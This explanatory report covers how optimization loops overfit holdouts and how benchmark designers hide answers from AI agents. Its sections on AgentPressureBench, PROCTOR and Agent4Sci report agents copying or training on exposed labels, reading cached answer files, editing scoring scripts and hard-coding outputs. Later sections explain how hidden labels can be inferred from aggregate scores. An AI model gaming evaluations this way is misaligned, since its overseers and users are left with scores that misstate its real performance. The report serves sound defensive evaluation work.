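# Keeping a holdout hidden from an optimization loop: separate data, concealed answers and aggregate-only scores

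## What is a holdout, and how can an optimization loop overfit it?

A holdout is a set of examples with known answers that developers set aside while they build a model, so that they can later measure how well it does on cases it has not seen. The classic procedure splits a dataset at random, fits a predictor to one part and estimates its accuracy on the other. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this estimate depends on the predictor being independent of the holdout. They add that people rarely use a holdout only once in practice, and that the predictor may no longer be independent when the holdout is reused.

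An optimization loop uses its holdout repeatedly by design. An *optimizer* (a person, a search algorithm or an AI agent) proposes a *candidate*, which is what is being improved, such as a model, a prompt, a program or an agent design. A *grader*, which holds the answers, compares the candidate's output with them and returns a score. The optimizer then revises the candidate and requests another score. Each request is one *query*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe a form now common in systems built on large language models (LLMs), in which the system proposes an edit to its own instructions, memory, tools or code, scores the edit on a finite set of tasks, and keeps it if it scores better than what it would replace. The loop's logs show this same score as progress, but it can rise without any improvement in real performance.

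### Three kinds of data

What a score is worth depends on how much the optimizer has already learned from the data behind it. Three roles follow.

| Role | What the optimizer may see | When it gets scores | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | Inputs and answers | At any time | Training set |
| Scored holdout | No answers | While the loop runs | Validation set, public leaderboard |
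| Final holdout | No answers | Never; scoring takes place after the loop has ended | Test set, private leaderboard |

The terms "validation set" and "test set" are used loosely. A validation set is a scored holdout only if someone other than the optimizer holds the answers. An agent that splits its own data and grades itself can read the answers, so its validation set is part of the development set. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, tries a stricter arrangement in which the harness (the software around the agent) cuts a fixed validation split from the training data and withholds the target values. A benchmark's test set also works as a scored holdout if developers consult it between versions of their model.

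Machine learning competitions separate the two kinds of holdout. On the competition platform Kaggle, participants receive the test inputs without the labels and submit predictions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that Kaggle splits the test items into two parts. One part is used to compute the public leaderboard, which participants watch during the contest, and the other is used to compute the private leaderboard, which ranks everyone after the contest closes.

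*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar separation inside an agent loop. A coordinating program splits the test cases once, at the start, and keeps the split fixed. The sub-agents see only the development part. After each iteration, the coordinator extracts a single pass rate from the held-out part. This is an *aggregate score*, one number for a whole set with no results for individual items. It is meant only for monitoring overfitting and must not be used as a target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses the same design and notes that aggregate feedback still carries information if it repeatedly influences which candidate survives or when the loop stops. In that case, the monitoring set has become a scored holdout, and the developers need another, untouched set for their final figure.

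### The overfitting gap

The *overfitting gap* is a candidate's score on the data used to select it minus its expected score on fresh data from the same source. For a candidate f and selection items x₁, …, xₙ,

gap(f) = (1/n) · Σ s(f, xᵢ) − E[s(f, x)],

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can observe the expectation directly, so researchers estimate it on a large set of items that played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang, who call the gap "inflation", set aside 600 items per task for this purpose. Small models of the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions for text classification and school mathematics, and the loop kept whatever scored best on a reused selection set. With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items the excess was 1 to 5 points.

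A large gap does not prove that the loop chose badly, because candidates that all score ten points too high are still in the right order. A loop can also choose badly when the gap is small. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* therefore measures a different quantity, the selection gap, which is the distance between the submission that an agent picks by validation score and the one that does best on the true test.

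### How far luck can move a score

Take one candidate, fixed before anyone drew the holdout. Its score is the average of n independent right-or-wrong results, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average strays from the true accuracy by more than ε:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For n = 1,000 this is 0.043, so the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% probability. Halving this margin takes four times as many items, because the margin is proportional to 1/√n.

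Small holdouts do badly by this measure. The largest suite in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had 81 development cases and 19 held-out ones. One optimization pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the development cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, and the paper considers such close agreement unlikely to be coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, and Hoeffding's interval for a single score on 19 cases is ±31 points, so the agreement hardly settles whether the gain generalizes. The developers use no holdout for suites with fewer than twenty cases.

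If 1,000 candidates are fixed in advance and all scored on the same 1,000 items, the chance that at least one score strays by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound, which Blum and Hardt state for k candidates as 2k · exp(−2ε²n). With k = 1,000, the 95% interval widens to ±7.3 points and holds for every candidate at once. The increase is modest for a thousand times as many candidates because the width depends on k only through its logarithm. A million fixed candidates would need ±9.4 points.

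The wider interval matters because a loop selects the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer by coin flip on 1,000 items, half labelled yes and half no. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier scores about 55%, and the extra five points are all overfitting gap. The single-candidate interval of ±4.3 points around that score would exclude the true accuracy, but the interval of ±7.3 points includes it.

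On a small set, choosing the best of a few candidates is enough to inflate the score. Hu and Tang give the expected maximum of four standard normal draws as about 1.03. If candidates answer 16 items by coin flip, the standard deviation of each one's score is 12.5 points, so the best of four will score about 63% on average.

Even a single candidate can produce a gap if the loop keeps only apparent improvements. Hu and Tang give the example of a rewrite that lowers true performance by one standard error. It usually loses the comparison with the current version. When noise makes it win, its measured gain overstates its true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard error even though performance has dropped. Such harmful rewrites were common in their experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence starting instruction, only 4 to 39%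 of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

Noise can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether claims have support each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out items.

Picking the best-scoring attempt from a large pool can go wrong even when no attempt is revised. *The Little Scientist* (2026) tested this on a genomics task with pools of independent, one-shot attempts by LLM agents. The researchers picked the attempt with the best score on a small proxy test of 15 synthetic transcription factors (proteins that bind DNA), then scored it on a fuller benchmark. In one pool, the winner's benchmark score fell as the number of attempts grew. In another, which contained no pathological attempts, it rose and levelled off. The proxy differs from the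 benchmark in kind as well as in size, so the fall is partly due to a poor proxy and does not measure the overfitting gap alone.

### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

Every interval above assumes that the choice of candidates did not depend on the holdout. Hoeffding's inequality treats the n results as independent draws, each right with probability equal to the candidate's true accuracy. Suppose a loop keeps a rewrite because it got four extra items right by luck. The next rewrite is based on it and inherits many of those lucky answers, so it does better on these items than it would on fresh ones, and the assumption no longer holds.

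*Adaptive reuse* means choosing the next candidate in the light of earlier scores on the same data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how ordinary it is: a team sees a better score and tweaks its approach, or sees a worse one and tries another strategy. Nobody on the team has read a label, yet their model now depends on the holdout. Blum and Hardt write the dependence as

fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁),

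where fₜ is the t-th candidate, Rₜ its returned score and A the optimizer's way of choosing.

The union bound must cover every candidate the optimizer might have proposed, including those it would have proposed if the scores had been different. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so nine queries can produce 1,001⁹ (about 10²⁷) different score histories, each of which may lead to a different tenth candidate. Covering them all gives a margin of ±18 points at 95% confidence, compared with ±5.5 for ten candidates fixed in advance. The wider margin is a worst case, since few optimizers react to every small difference in scores, but without knowing how the optimizer works, one cannot guarantee a much smaller margin when it receives exact scores.

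Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst overfitting a holdout. They drew 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. The analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both. Her classifier combined the votes of the 500 most strongly correlated of these. Its accuracy on the holdout averaged over 63% across 100 runs. If she had instead fixed 10,000 classifiers in advance, then with 95% probability all of their holdout accuracies would have been within 2.5 points of the true values. She used only a summary number for each attribute from the holdout and never needed an individual label.

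The standard remedy is to use fresh data for each new decision. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that splitting a dataset among m successive procedures leaves each one, on average, with one m-th of the data. If the analyst instead reuses the whole dataset and receives exact averages, the number of examples needed to keep all m answers accurate can grow in proportion to m, whereas it grows only with log m for queries fixed in advance. A careful *release rule*, which determines what the grader returns for each query (an exact score, a rounded one, a noisy one or a single bit), can reduce the extra data needed.

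### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew about this effect long before online leaderboards. In 1983 David Freedman generated 100 rows of random numbers, with 50 predictors and an unrelated response. He then ran what amounts to an optimization loop with a single revision. He fitted a regression on all 50 predictors, kept those that were significant at the lax 25% level, and fitted a second regression on them using the same 100 rows.

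Freedman ran the simulation ten times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran it 1,000 times. The F test, which checks whether the predictors jointly explain anything, gave an average p-value of 0.50 in the first regression, as expected for noise, and 0.011 in the second, well under the customary 5% threshold. R², the share of variance explained, fell only from 0.50 to 0.31, although the screen removes about three quarters of noise predictors. Twelve or thirteen noise predictors fixed in advance would give an R² of about 0.125.

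A stricter screen makes the confidence intervals less reliable. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a smaller version of the experiment with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors, using stepwise selection, which adds and drops predictors according to their significance. When predictors were selected at the 15% level, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient of zero only 41.9% of the time. At the 5% level, they report, coverage falls to zero, because a predictor enters only when its interval excludes the true value.

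### Three routes to a false score, and four safeguards

In Freedman's simulation, the analyst could see all the data. An optimizer scored on a holdout can inflate its candidate's score by reading the answers, inferring them from the scores, or selecting candidates that score well by chance.

The most direct way to overfit a holdout is to read its answers. They may be in a file that an agent can open, or in the grader's feedback. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that in prompt optimization, cases, expected answers and detailed critiques can end up almost word for word in the prompt being optimized. Two safeguards address this. Separation keeps the examples that the optimizer learns from out of the set used to grade it, and hiding puts the held-out answers where the optimizer cannot access them.

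An optimizer that cannot read the answers may still work them out, for instance by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score changes. Returning only aggregate scores slows this down but doesn't prevent it. On a two-choice test, per-item results would reveal the whole answer key in one query, whereas an optimizer that sees only total scores needs many queries to work it out.

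A loop can select on noise without seeing the held-out answers or trying to cheat. None of the 1,000 coin-flippers saw an answer, yet picking the best by aggregate score still produced a winner at 55%. This involved no *leakage*, which is any route by which information about held-out answers reaches the optimizer beyond what the designers meant to release. Keeping a final holdout separate from the one the loop scores against protects against this kind of selection. Because the final holdout returns nothing until the loop has ended, the winner counts as a candidate fixed in advance, and the interval of ±4.3 points applies again to its score on 1,000 fresh items. If the developers then score twenty finalists on the final holdout and publish the best, they are selecting on noise again.

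An auditor can check whether the other safeguards worked by searching candidates for copied test items, examining the sequence of queries for signs of probing, and comparing scores on the holdout with scores on data the loop never used. These checks can catch cases where the loop read the holdout or inferred its answers despite the safeguards. The score comparison also measures how much of the reported gain was luck.

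## How are held-out answers kept from an optimizer that can read files and run code?

An AI coding agent can open files and run the programs it writes, so it can use any test answers stored in the folder where it works. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this. In their setup, a user asks an agent to improve a machine-learning model and judges progress by a "public score", which is calculated from an evaluation file in the agent's folder. The file includes the labels (the correct answers). They use the term *public score exploitation* for using these labels to raise the score without improving the model on hidden data.

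### What agents do with answers they can read

The researchers began with a pilot on 1,000 records from a census dataset, each with a yes-or-no label to predict. They gave the agent 600 records for training and 200 labelled records for the public score, and kept the other 200 private. In each round, the agent wrote a script, the researchers ran it, and an automated user reported the public accuracy and asked for a higher score, with a target of 95%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs of up to ten rounds. All ten runs reached 100% public accuracy, while accuracy on the private records averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the public labels in round 1.4 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

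One of GPT-5.4's scripts shows how the two figures can differ so much. It trained an ordinary classifier but used it only if the evaluation file had no label column. Otherwise, the script copied the labels into its predictions. The public score therefore measured the copying, and only data supplied without labels could show how good the classifier was.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench, a set of 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions: 10 on tables, 12 on text and 12 on images. Each task is a small code repository with training data, a labelled public evaluation file and a private set that the agent never receives. Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. The agents exploited the public labels in 403 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the rates it reports for each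 family of models.) Every task had at least one such run, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent that never exploited the labels. The instructions told the agents that the public file contained labels and did not forbid using them, so the 30% measures how often agents take an available shortcut, not how often they break a rule.

An AI judge classified the 1,107 rounds in which exploitation occurred, and a round could fall into several categories. The agent copied labels into its predictions in 52.6% of these rounds, trained on them in 47.0%, used them to tune settings in 9.6%, and took some other shortcut in 14.4%. GPT models mostly copied the labels (94.1% of their exploitative rounds), while Claude models mostly trained on them (70.8%). Copying is easier to notice because it tends to produce a perfect score at once, while a model trained on the public labels can produce a high score that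 looks more ordinary. On a task of locating handwritten Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

More capable agents tended to exploit more often. The Spearman correlation between the 13 agents' best private scores and how often they exploited was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Differences between developers may explain part of this, since exploitation occurred in 61.0% of GPT runs and 27.3% of Claude runs but was rare or absent in DeepSeek R1 and the Llama models. Exploiting also led some capable agents to stop early. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs but ranked only near the middle on private scores, because many of its runs reached a perfect public score early and stopped.

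Pressure from the user made exploitation start sooner. The researchers varied the tone of the automated user on three tasks with four agents, running each combination once, so each tone had 12 runs. With polite requests, 25% of runs had exploited the labels by round 5, and the average first exploit came at round 19.67. With demanding messages full of exclamation marks, the default in the main experiment, those figures were 75% and round 4.08. With insults, the share was 41.7%, but the difference from demanding messages is only five runs versus nine and could easily be chance.

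All these counts depend on the AI judge. GPT-5 mini screened each round, and GPT-5.4, itself one of the agents under test, examined the rounds it flagged. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, four people labelled a random sample of 216 rounds. They agreed substantially on the rounds they labelled in common (Fleiss' κ of 0.754, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 197 of 214 rounds, or 92.1%. It missed exploitation in 15 rounds and wrongly reported it in two, so the true number of exploitative runs is probably higher than 403.

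Explicitly forbidding agents to use the labels greatly reduced exploitation. On the same three tasks and four agents, all 12 runs exploited the labels under the default prompt. With an instruction to treat the labels as part of a held-out test, 75% of runs still did. With an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, one run in 12 did. In one run under this ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the labels, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. Under the held-out test instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels but then copied them into its submission.

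An optimizer can overfit to answers it has been shown, even without file access. In prompt optimization, one LLM rewrites the instructions that another LLM follows, using feedback on the second model's mistakes. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tried this on the legal task of deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence rules. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test items right. After two rounds with the test items withheld, the new prompt got 47 right (73.4%). When the optimizer received the same test items as feedback, its prompt got 61 right (95.3%). This was a single comparison with an early version of their optimizer, but the difference was 14 of the 64 items.

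In a later run on the same task, the optimizer saw every validation item that its edits had fixed or broken, along with the right answer, and the system kept the prompt with the best validation accuracy. The number of correct answers rose from 19 to 24 on the 25 validation items, but only from 35 to 36 on 49 test items that the optimizer never saw. The final prompt shared no eight consecutive words with the dataset. It gave a general-looking six-step procedure for recognizing hearsay, but the procedure suited the validation items much better than the test items.

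### Removing the answers, layer by layer

Three systems from 2026 keep answers out of an optimizer's reach. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a loop in which one agent, the solver, attempts tasks, and another, the evolver, rewrites the solver's written instructions, called skills. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether research agents can improve a small language model by changing its training data, its training code and, on some tasks, the software around it. The third system is PROCTOR, a prompt optimizer described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. PROCTOR's coordinator extracts only a pass rate from the held-out cases.

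The designers assign every item to the development set or a holdout before the loop produces its first candidate, and the optimizer must have no way to change the assignment afterwards. Otherwise it could raise its score by moving hard items out of the holdout, and the gain would look the same as a real improvement. EvoSkill v2 gives part of this work to a third agent, the benchmark adaptor, which reads the user's description of a benchmark and writes a file that assigns each task to training, validation or test, following the user's split if there is one. The system freezes this file before the evolver writes any skills. Huang and colleagues separate splitting the tasks from writing skills because an agent that did both could respond to a low score by changing which tasks count. PROCTOR runs the starting prompt on all cases once, then divides them so that passed and failed cases are equally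 represented in both parts.

**Related items should stay together.** A random split is unsafe when several items share an answer. SpreadsheetBench v2, one of the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, asks an agent to edit Excel workbooks and compares the result with a reference workbook. In its debugging category, ten tasks can share one reference workbook. The researchers used 218 tasks, 57 of them for training. If they had drawn those 57 at random, a held-out task from a full group of ten would have shared its reference workbook with at least one training task about 94% of the time. The evolver could open the reference workbooks of training tasks, so it could have read the answers to most such held-out tasks. The researchers therefore put all tasks that share a workbook, a family of formulas or a template folder into the same part of the split.

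Grouping also makes overfitting visible. After the evolver revised the skills twice, the solver passed 36 of the 57 training tasks in all three attempts, up from 10. On the 57 validation tasks, that count rose from 5 to 10. Two of the four final skills dealt with workbook templates that occur only in the training set. If the holdout had included tasks from the same templates, those two skills could have raised the held-out score too, and the gain would have looked like a general improvement.

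**One method is to keep the answers off machines that don't need them.** In EvoSkill v2, the evolver's machine holds only training material: records of the solver's training attempts, their scores, the solver's working folders and a reference folder. The system never uploads validation or test attempts to it. The answers must also be kept from the candidate, because it has to work on held-out items to get a score.

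In PROCTOR's early runs, the agents under evaluation had file tools and worked in folders that still held cached results from earlier evaluations. They opened the old result files, found the expected answer for the current case and repeated it word for word. On a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, this gave a score of 100%. After the developers deleted the cached files and removed the file tools, the same skill scored 68.1%. Across six suites, runs with access to cached answers always reported 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The loss of the tools may explain part of the difference, since some agents without tools got stuck trying to call them. Anyone isolating a holdout therefore has to check logs, caches and old outputs for answers, as well as the original data.

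**Grading can run outside the optimizer's environment.** A grader needs the answers, so running it on the optimizer's machine would put them within the optimizer's reach. The optimizer might also alter the grader's code. VibeTraining-Bench runs research and grading in separate containers, which are isolated software environments with their own files. The research agent requests a score through a controlled interface, the grader runs the candidate in its own container, and only the permitted feedback comes back. The agent submits the improved system itself, so it never needs the test questions. This gives more protection than a competition in which participants download the test inputs and upload predictions, because those participants can study the inputs, label them by hand or look up the answers.

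Many benchmarks lack such separation. Peng and colleagues, who developed a competing benchmark, compared it with eight others that test whether agents can improve AI systems. They report that only three of the eight fully keep the final test out of reach during development, and they mark a fourth as partial or poorly documented. They also note that PostTrainBench, which lacks this protection, has reported agents training on test data.

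Blocking network access helps keep answers hidden, because many benchmarks are public and an agent with internet access may be able to download answers that its designers removed from its folder. The public release of SpreadsheetBench v2, for instance, includes the reference workbooks. VibeTraining-Bench blocks external network access for its research agents. EvoSkill v2 lets the solver and the evolver reach only the service that runs their language model, and also disables web search and page fetching for the solver. Blocking network access does not stop a model from using answers it memorized during training.

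Feedback on held-out items has to be filtered because detailed feedback can contain the answers. SkillOpt and SkillBoost, two optimizers that Huang and colleagues compared with EvoSkill v2, received the wrong cells from failed training attempts together with the expected values. This is useful on training tasks, but on a held-out task it would reveal part of the answer key. Error output that goes back to the optimizer can also leak held-out inputs, because a candidate program can be written to crash and print what it was reading. Records of a candidate's work on held-out items reveal the contents of those items too, so PROCTOR's protocol forbids reading, parsing or printing individual held-out failures.

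### What three designs send back

The three systems protect their final tests in similar ways, but they differ in how much information they give the optimizer about data outside the training set.

| System | What the optimizer can study in full | What returns from other data during the loop | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTraining-Bench | Training data | A validation score and a record of the candidate's work on each validation task | One run on a hidden test, with nothing returned |
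| EvoSkill v2 | Training tasks, attempts and scores, and in some runs the expected answers | Nothing | A hidden test of the last set of skills |
| PROCTOR | Training cases and their failures | One held-out pass rate per iteration, for the coordinator only | The last pass rate on the same held-out cases |

VibeTraining-Bench returns the most information. Its agents can request validation as often as their time budget of 16 or 24 hours allows, and each time they get a record of how the candidate handled every task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, GPT-6 Astra read these records and found that the candidate was using the wrong Python version. Correcting this raised the number of solved validation tasks from 45 to 55 out of 150 without further training. A total score alone would not have shown why the candidate was failing tasks.

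With this much feedback, the validation set works as a development set, so its score is weak evidence of performance on new tasks, which only the final test can measure. The isolated grader runs that test once, on the one candidate the agent selects before seeing any test result. The highest validation score often did not lead to the highest test score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score, but its final system scored 13.5% on the test, while Kimi-K3's scored 22.4%.

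This does not prove that the agents overfitted the validation tasks. For Terminal-Bench and two of the other four benchmarks, the validation tasks come from a different source than the test, so a candidate can do worse on the test because its tasks are of a different kind. On SWE-bench Verified, where both sets come from the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's chosen system scored higher on the hidden test (53.7%) than on the validation tasks (68 of 150, or 45.3%).

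EvoSkill v2 returns nothing to the evolver from outside the training set. It runs the solver on the validation tasks in every round, but does not show the evolver the results or use them to choose between versions. It accepts every set of skills the evolver writes and tests the last one. In this report's terms, the validation and test sets are both final holdouts.

Withholding validation scores should do some harm, because the loop cannot go back to an earlier version that did better on unseen tasks. In six runs the harm was small. In four, the last version had the best validation score or tied for it. In the other two, choosing by validation score would have selected an earlier version. In one of these, on SpreadsheetBench v2, the earlier version passed 111 of 312 held-out attempts and the last version passed 126. In the other, the earlier version passed one more attempt than the last.

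SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it raises the validation score. In a comparison where each optimizer received only pass-or-fail results for training attempts, 107 of 312 held-out attempts passed with SkillOpt's skills, 105 with EvoSkill v2's and 81 without any skills. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding validation scores, but it does show that a loop can improve on unseen tasks without any feedback from them.

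PROCTOR falls between the other two. Its coordinator logs an overfitting warning if the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not. Only the training rate determines whether an edit stays, and the loop stops when that rate has failed to improve for three iterations. The held-out rate therefore has no formal influence on which candidate survives. If the developers themselves start to act on the held-out rate, though, PROCTOR has no further untouched set. Most of these holdouts contain only four to eight cases, so the warning can detect little more than a collapse in the held-out rate.

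A loop with plenty of data can combine these designs. The optimizer gets complete records from development tasks to help it diagnose failures, and at most a total score from the scored holdout. Much of what GPT-6 Astra learned from its validation records could have come from records of training tasks, which EvoSkill v2's evolver relies on. Designers with little data have a harder choice, because the optimizer can't learn from the items they withhold.

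### Why a barrier is stronger than an instruction

Telling the optimizer not to use the answers is simpler than hiding them, but it may not stop every run from using them. The explicit prohibition in AgentPressureBench reduced exploitation from 12 of 12 runs to one of 12. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 38%. Even if the rate were one in 12, the probability that at least one of 20 independent runs would copy the answers is 82%. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring run would then probably keep one that copied, because copying produces a perfect score.

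The effect of an instruction also depends on details that should not matter. A prompt written by PROCTOR's developers told an agent to read a reference file, which made four cases time out in a test environment without file tools. Adding an instruction not to call file tools when none were available fixed two of them. The other two worked only after the developers moved nearly the same text above the original instruction and stated that it took priority. The agent had nothing to gain by ignoring this instruction, whereas a rule against reading answers has to work even when breaking it would raise the score.

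A prompt optimization loop edits the target agent's instructions, so it can also add instructions to read files or run commands. Across about 50 iterations, PROCTOR's automatic checks rejected three proposed edits of this kind. The check searches new text for known phrases, so an unfamiliar wording could pass, but an agent without file tools cannot open a file however the prompt is worded.

Huang and colleagues likewise argue that EvoSkill v2's isolation holds even if the evolver tries to get around it, because the software that runs the loop controls what reaches the evolver's machine. Similarly, PROCTOR's software fixes each sub-agent's permissions when it creates that sub-agent. The sub-agents cannot write files, connect to outside services or start other agents, and they see only the text the coordinator passes to them.

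These barriers depend on the component that chooses what to let through. In EvoSkill v2, that is partly the benchmark adaptor, an LLM agent that can read all the data and the grader's code. It fills the reference folder for the evolver, and a written instruction keeps it from including held-out answers. The researchers checked the folders by hand and found that it had complied. Mechanically comparing the folder with the list of held-out tasks would give a firmer guarantee, at least against direct copies. PROCTOR's coordinator has a comparable role. It must be able to run the held-out cases, so the separation protects them from the sub-agents but not from the coordinator. Isolation also does not help if the grader is wrong, and an earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found a defect in one.

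An instruction is worth including even when there is a barrier. It takes only one sentence and tells the agent which data it may use for each purpose. When an agent splits its own labelled data, the instruction may be the only safeguard, because no barrier stops the agent from training on the part reserved for checking.

### What an unprepared codebase exposes

Most research code predates these precautions. It was written for colleagues to run, and often includes the test data, the answers and the scoring script in one repository. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such repositories unmodified. They used 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The agent received the paper, the original code, the data and a task description, and had to improve the published result. It gamed the evaluation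 on five of the 12 tasks.

The researchers found four kinds of gaming. In some cases the agent scored its model on a favourable part of the test set and reported that score as the main result. In others it used the test set to choose models or settings, or examined test inputs on which the model had failed. It also replaced the official metric with its own or edited the scoring script. In the most blatant cases, it wrote final outputs directly into the code or copied predictions from earlier runs.

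These failures can happen without any intent to cheat. Zhong and colleagues point out that scientific repositories often lack a clearly defined metric, a fixed data split or complete training and evaluation scripts, so an agent must fill the gaps itself. If the code does not specify the test set, for instance, the agent has to choose the examples, and it can choose ones that make its model look good. The agent also computes and reports its own score, so nobody else sees which choices it made.

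Hiding the answers would stop an agent from choosing settings on the test set, but an agent that reports its own results could still leave out bad ones or change the metric. To prevent that, someone else has to compute the score with a fixed script. An agent can also submit copied predictions whenever the grader accepts a file of outputs without running the model that supposedly produced them.

For their full study, Agent4Sci, the researchers prepared 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks before any agent started work. They first ran the official code to reproduce each published result, and admitted a task only if their figure matched the paper's within a set tolerance. Three benchmarks needed a training procedure that was missing from the original release. Two others needed a new validation set taken from the training data, because the researchers' rules prohibited using the test set to choose between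 saved versions of a model. The researchers then fixed the data splits, set the test data apart and created separate containers for development and evaluation. Two reviewers checked every task.

In each run, one agent worked on the model using only training and validation data, then handed over its code, saved models and logs. A second agent ran the submitted model on the hidden test set with the standard script. A third agent, the auditor, read the record of the run and looked for the kinds of gaming seen in the pilot. Four coding agents attempted the tasks, and the auditor flagged none of their runs. Three different agents repeated the audit on half of each coding agent's runs and also flagged none. Auditors from all three model families caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, which makes it less likely that they missed gaming in the full study.

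The drop from five gamed tasks out of 12 to no flagged runs cannot be attributed to isolation alone, because the researchers repaired the code, removed the test data, moved the scoring elsewhere and added an auditor all at once. They also chose the later tasks strictly, accepting ten of 497 candidate papers from one NeurIPS track, partly for the quality of their code. An agent connected to an ordinary research repository works in conditions closer to those of the pilot.

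## How much does an aggregate score reveal about hidden answers?

Suppose a grader holds 1,000 yes-or-no labels and returns only the exact accuracy of each submission. An optimizer submits any list of predictions and gets 512 right, for a score of 51.2%. It then changes its first prediction and submits again. The score rises to 51.3% if the new prediction is right and falls to 51.1% if the old one was, so the optimizer learns the first label either way. With n labels, changing one prediction always moves the accuracy by 1/n, so one starting query and n − 1 changes reveal all n labels. The last label needs no change because the starting score and the other labels determine it. AI research agents have extracted hidden labels from scores without being instructed to.

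More classes slow this method down. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged, so on a ten-class test it takes up to eight changes to identify the correct answer to a single item.

### How much information one score carries

An exact accuracy on n items can take n + 1 values, so it reveals at most log₂(n + 1) bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. For 1,000 items, that is just under 10 bits. If each label is equally likely to be yes or no, the answer key contains 1,000 bits, and no method can guarantee recovering it in fewer than about 100 queries. Testing one item at a time reveals one bit per query, about a tenth of the maximum.

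In practice, scores carry less than 10 bits because some values are far more likely than others. If the labels are coin flips, a submission written in advance will get about 500 right, give or take 16, so its score carries about 6 bits. Recovering all 1,000 labels with queries fixed in advance therefore takes at least 166 queries.

This problem resembles the board game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of colours and learns how many positions match. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, credit Erdős and Rényi with showing in 1963 that, for a row of n positions and two colours, the best strategy needs a number of guesses proportional to n/log n. Bshouty later found an efficient way to carry out such a strategy.

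### Inflating a score with random guesses

An optimizer can raise its score long before it knows every label. Blum and Hardt analyse an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits k random labelings, discards those that score below half, and combines the rest by majority vote on each item. Reversing the poor labelings works better than discarding them, since reversing every answer in a labeling that gets 480 of 1,000 binary items right produces one that gets 520 right.

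With 1,000 coin-flip labels and 100 random submissions, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example, so the average submission scores about 51.3% after the reversals. On any one item, the attacker can then expect 51.3 of the 100 votes to be right, with a standard deviation of 5. That is a quarter of a standard deviation above 50, so the final submission, which takes the majority vote on each item, scores about 60% on the holdout. Its accuracy on fresh items is still 50%, because the scores contained no information about those items' labels.

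The same steps give a general formula. After the reversals, the average submission is ahead of chance by 1/√(2πn). Over k votes this lead adds up to k/√(2πn), while the random scatter in the number of right votes grows only to √k/2. Dividing the lead by the scatter gives √(2k/(πn)), and for small values of this ratio the normal distribution gives

expected score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) · √(k/n).

The gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of queries and n is the number of items, so four times as many queries double it. Blum and Hardt prove that their version also achieves a gain of this order, with probability of at least two thirds.

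Feldman and colleagues improve the vote by weighting each submission by its score, so that a labeling with 540 right answers counts for more than one with 505. They prove that no other attack does better if it submits uniformly random labelings and then decides each item separately. In the example, the expected score is about 62% with weighting, 60% without it, and 57% if the attacker discards the poor submissions.

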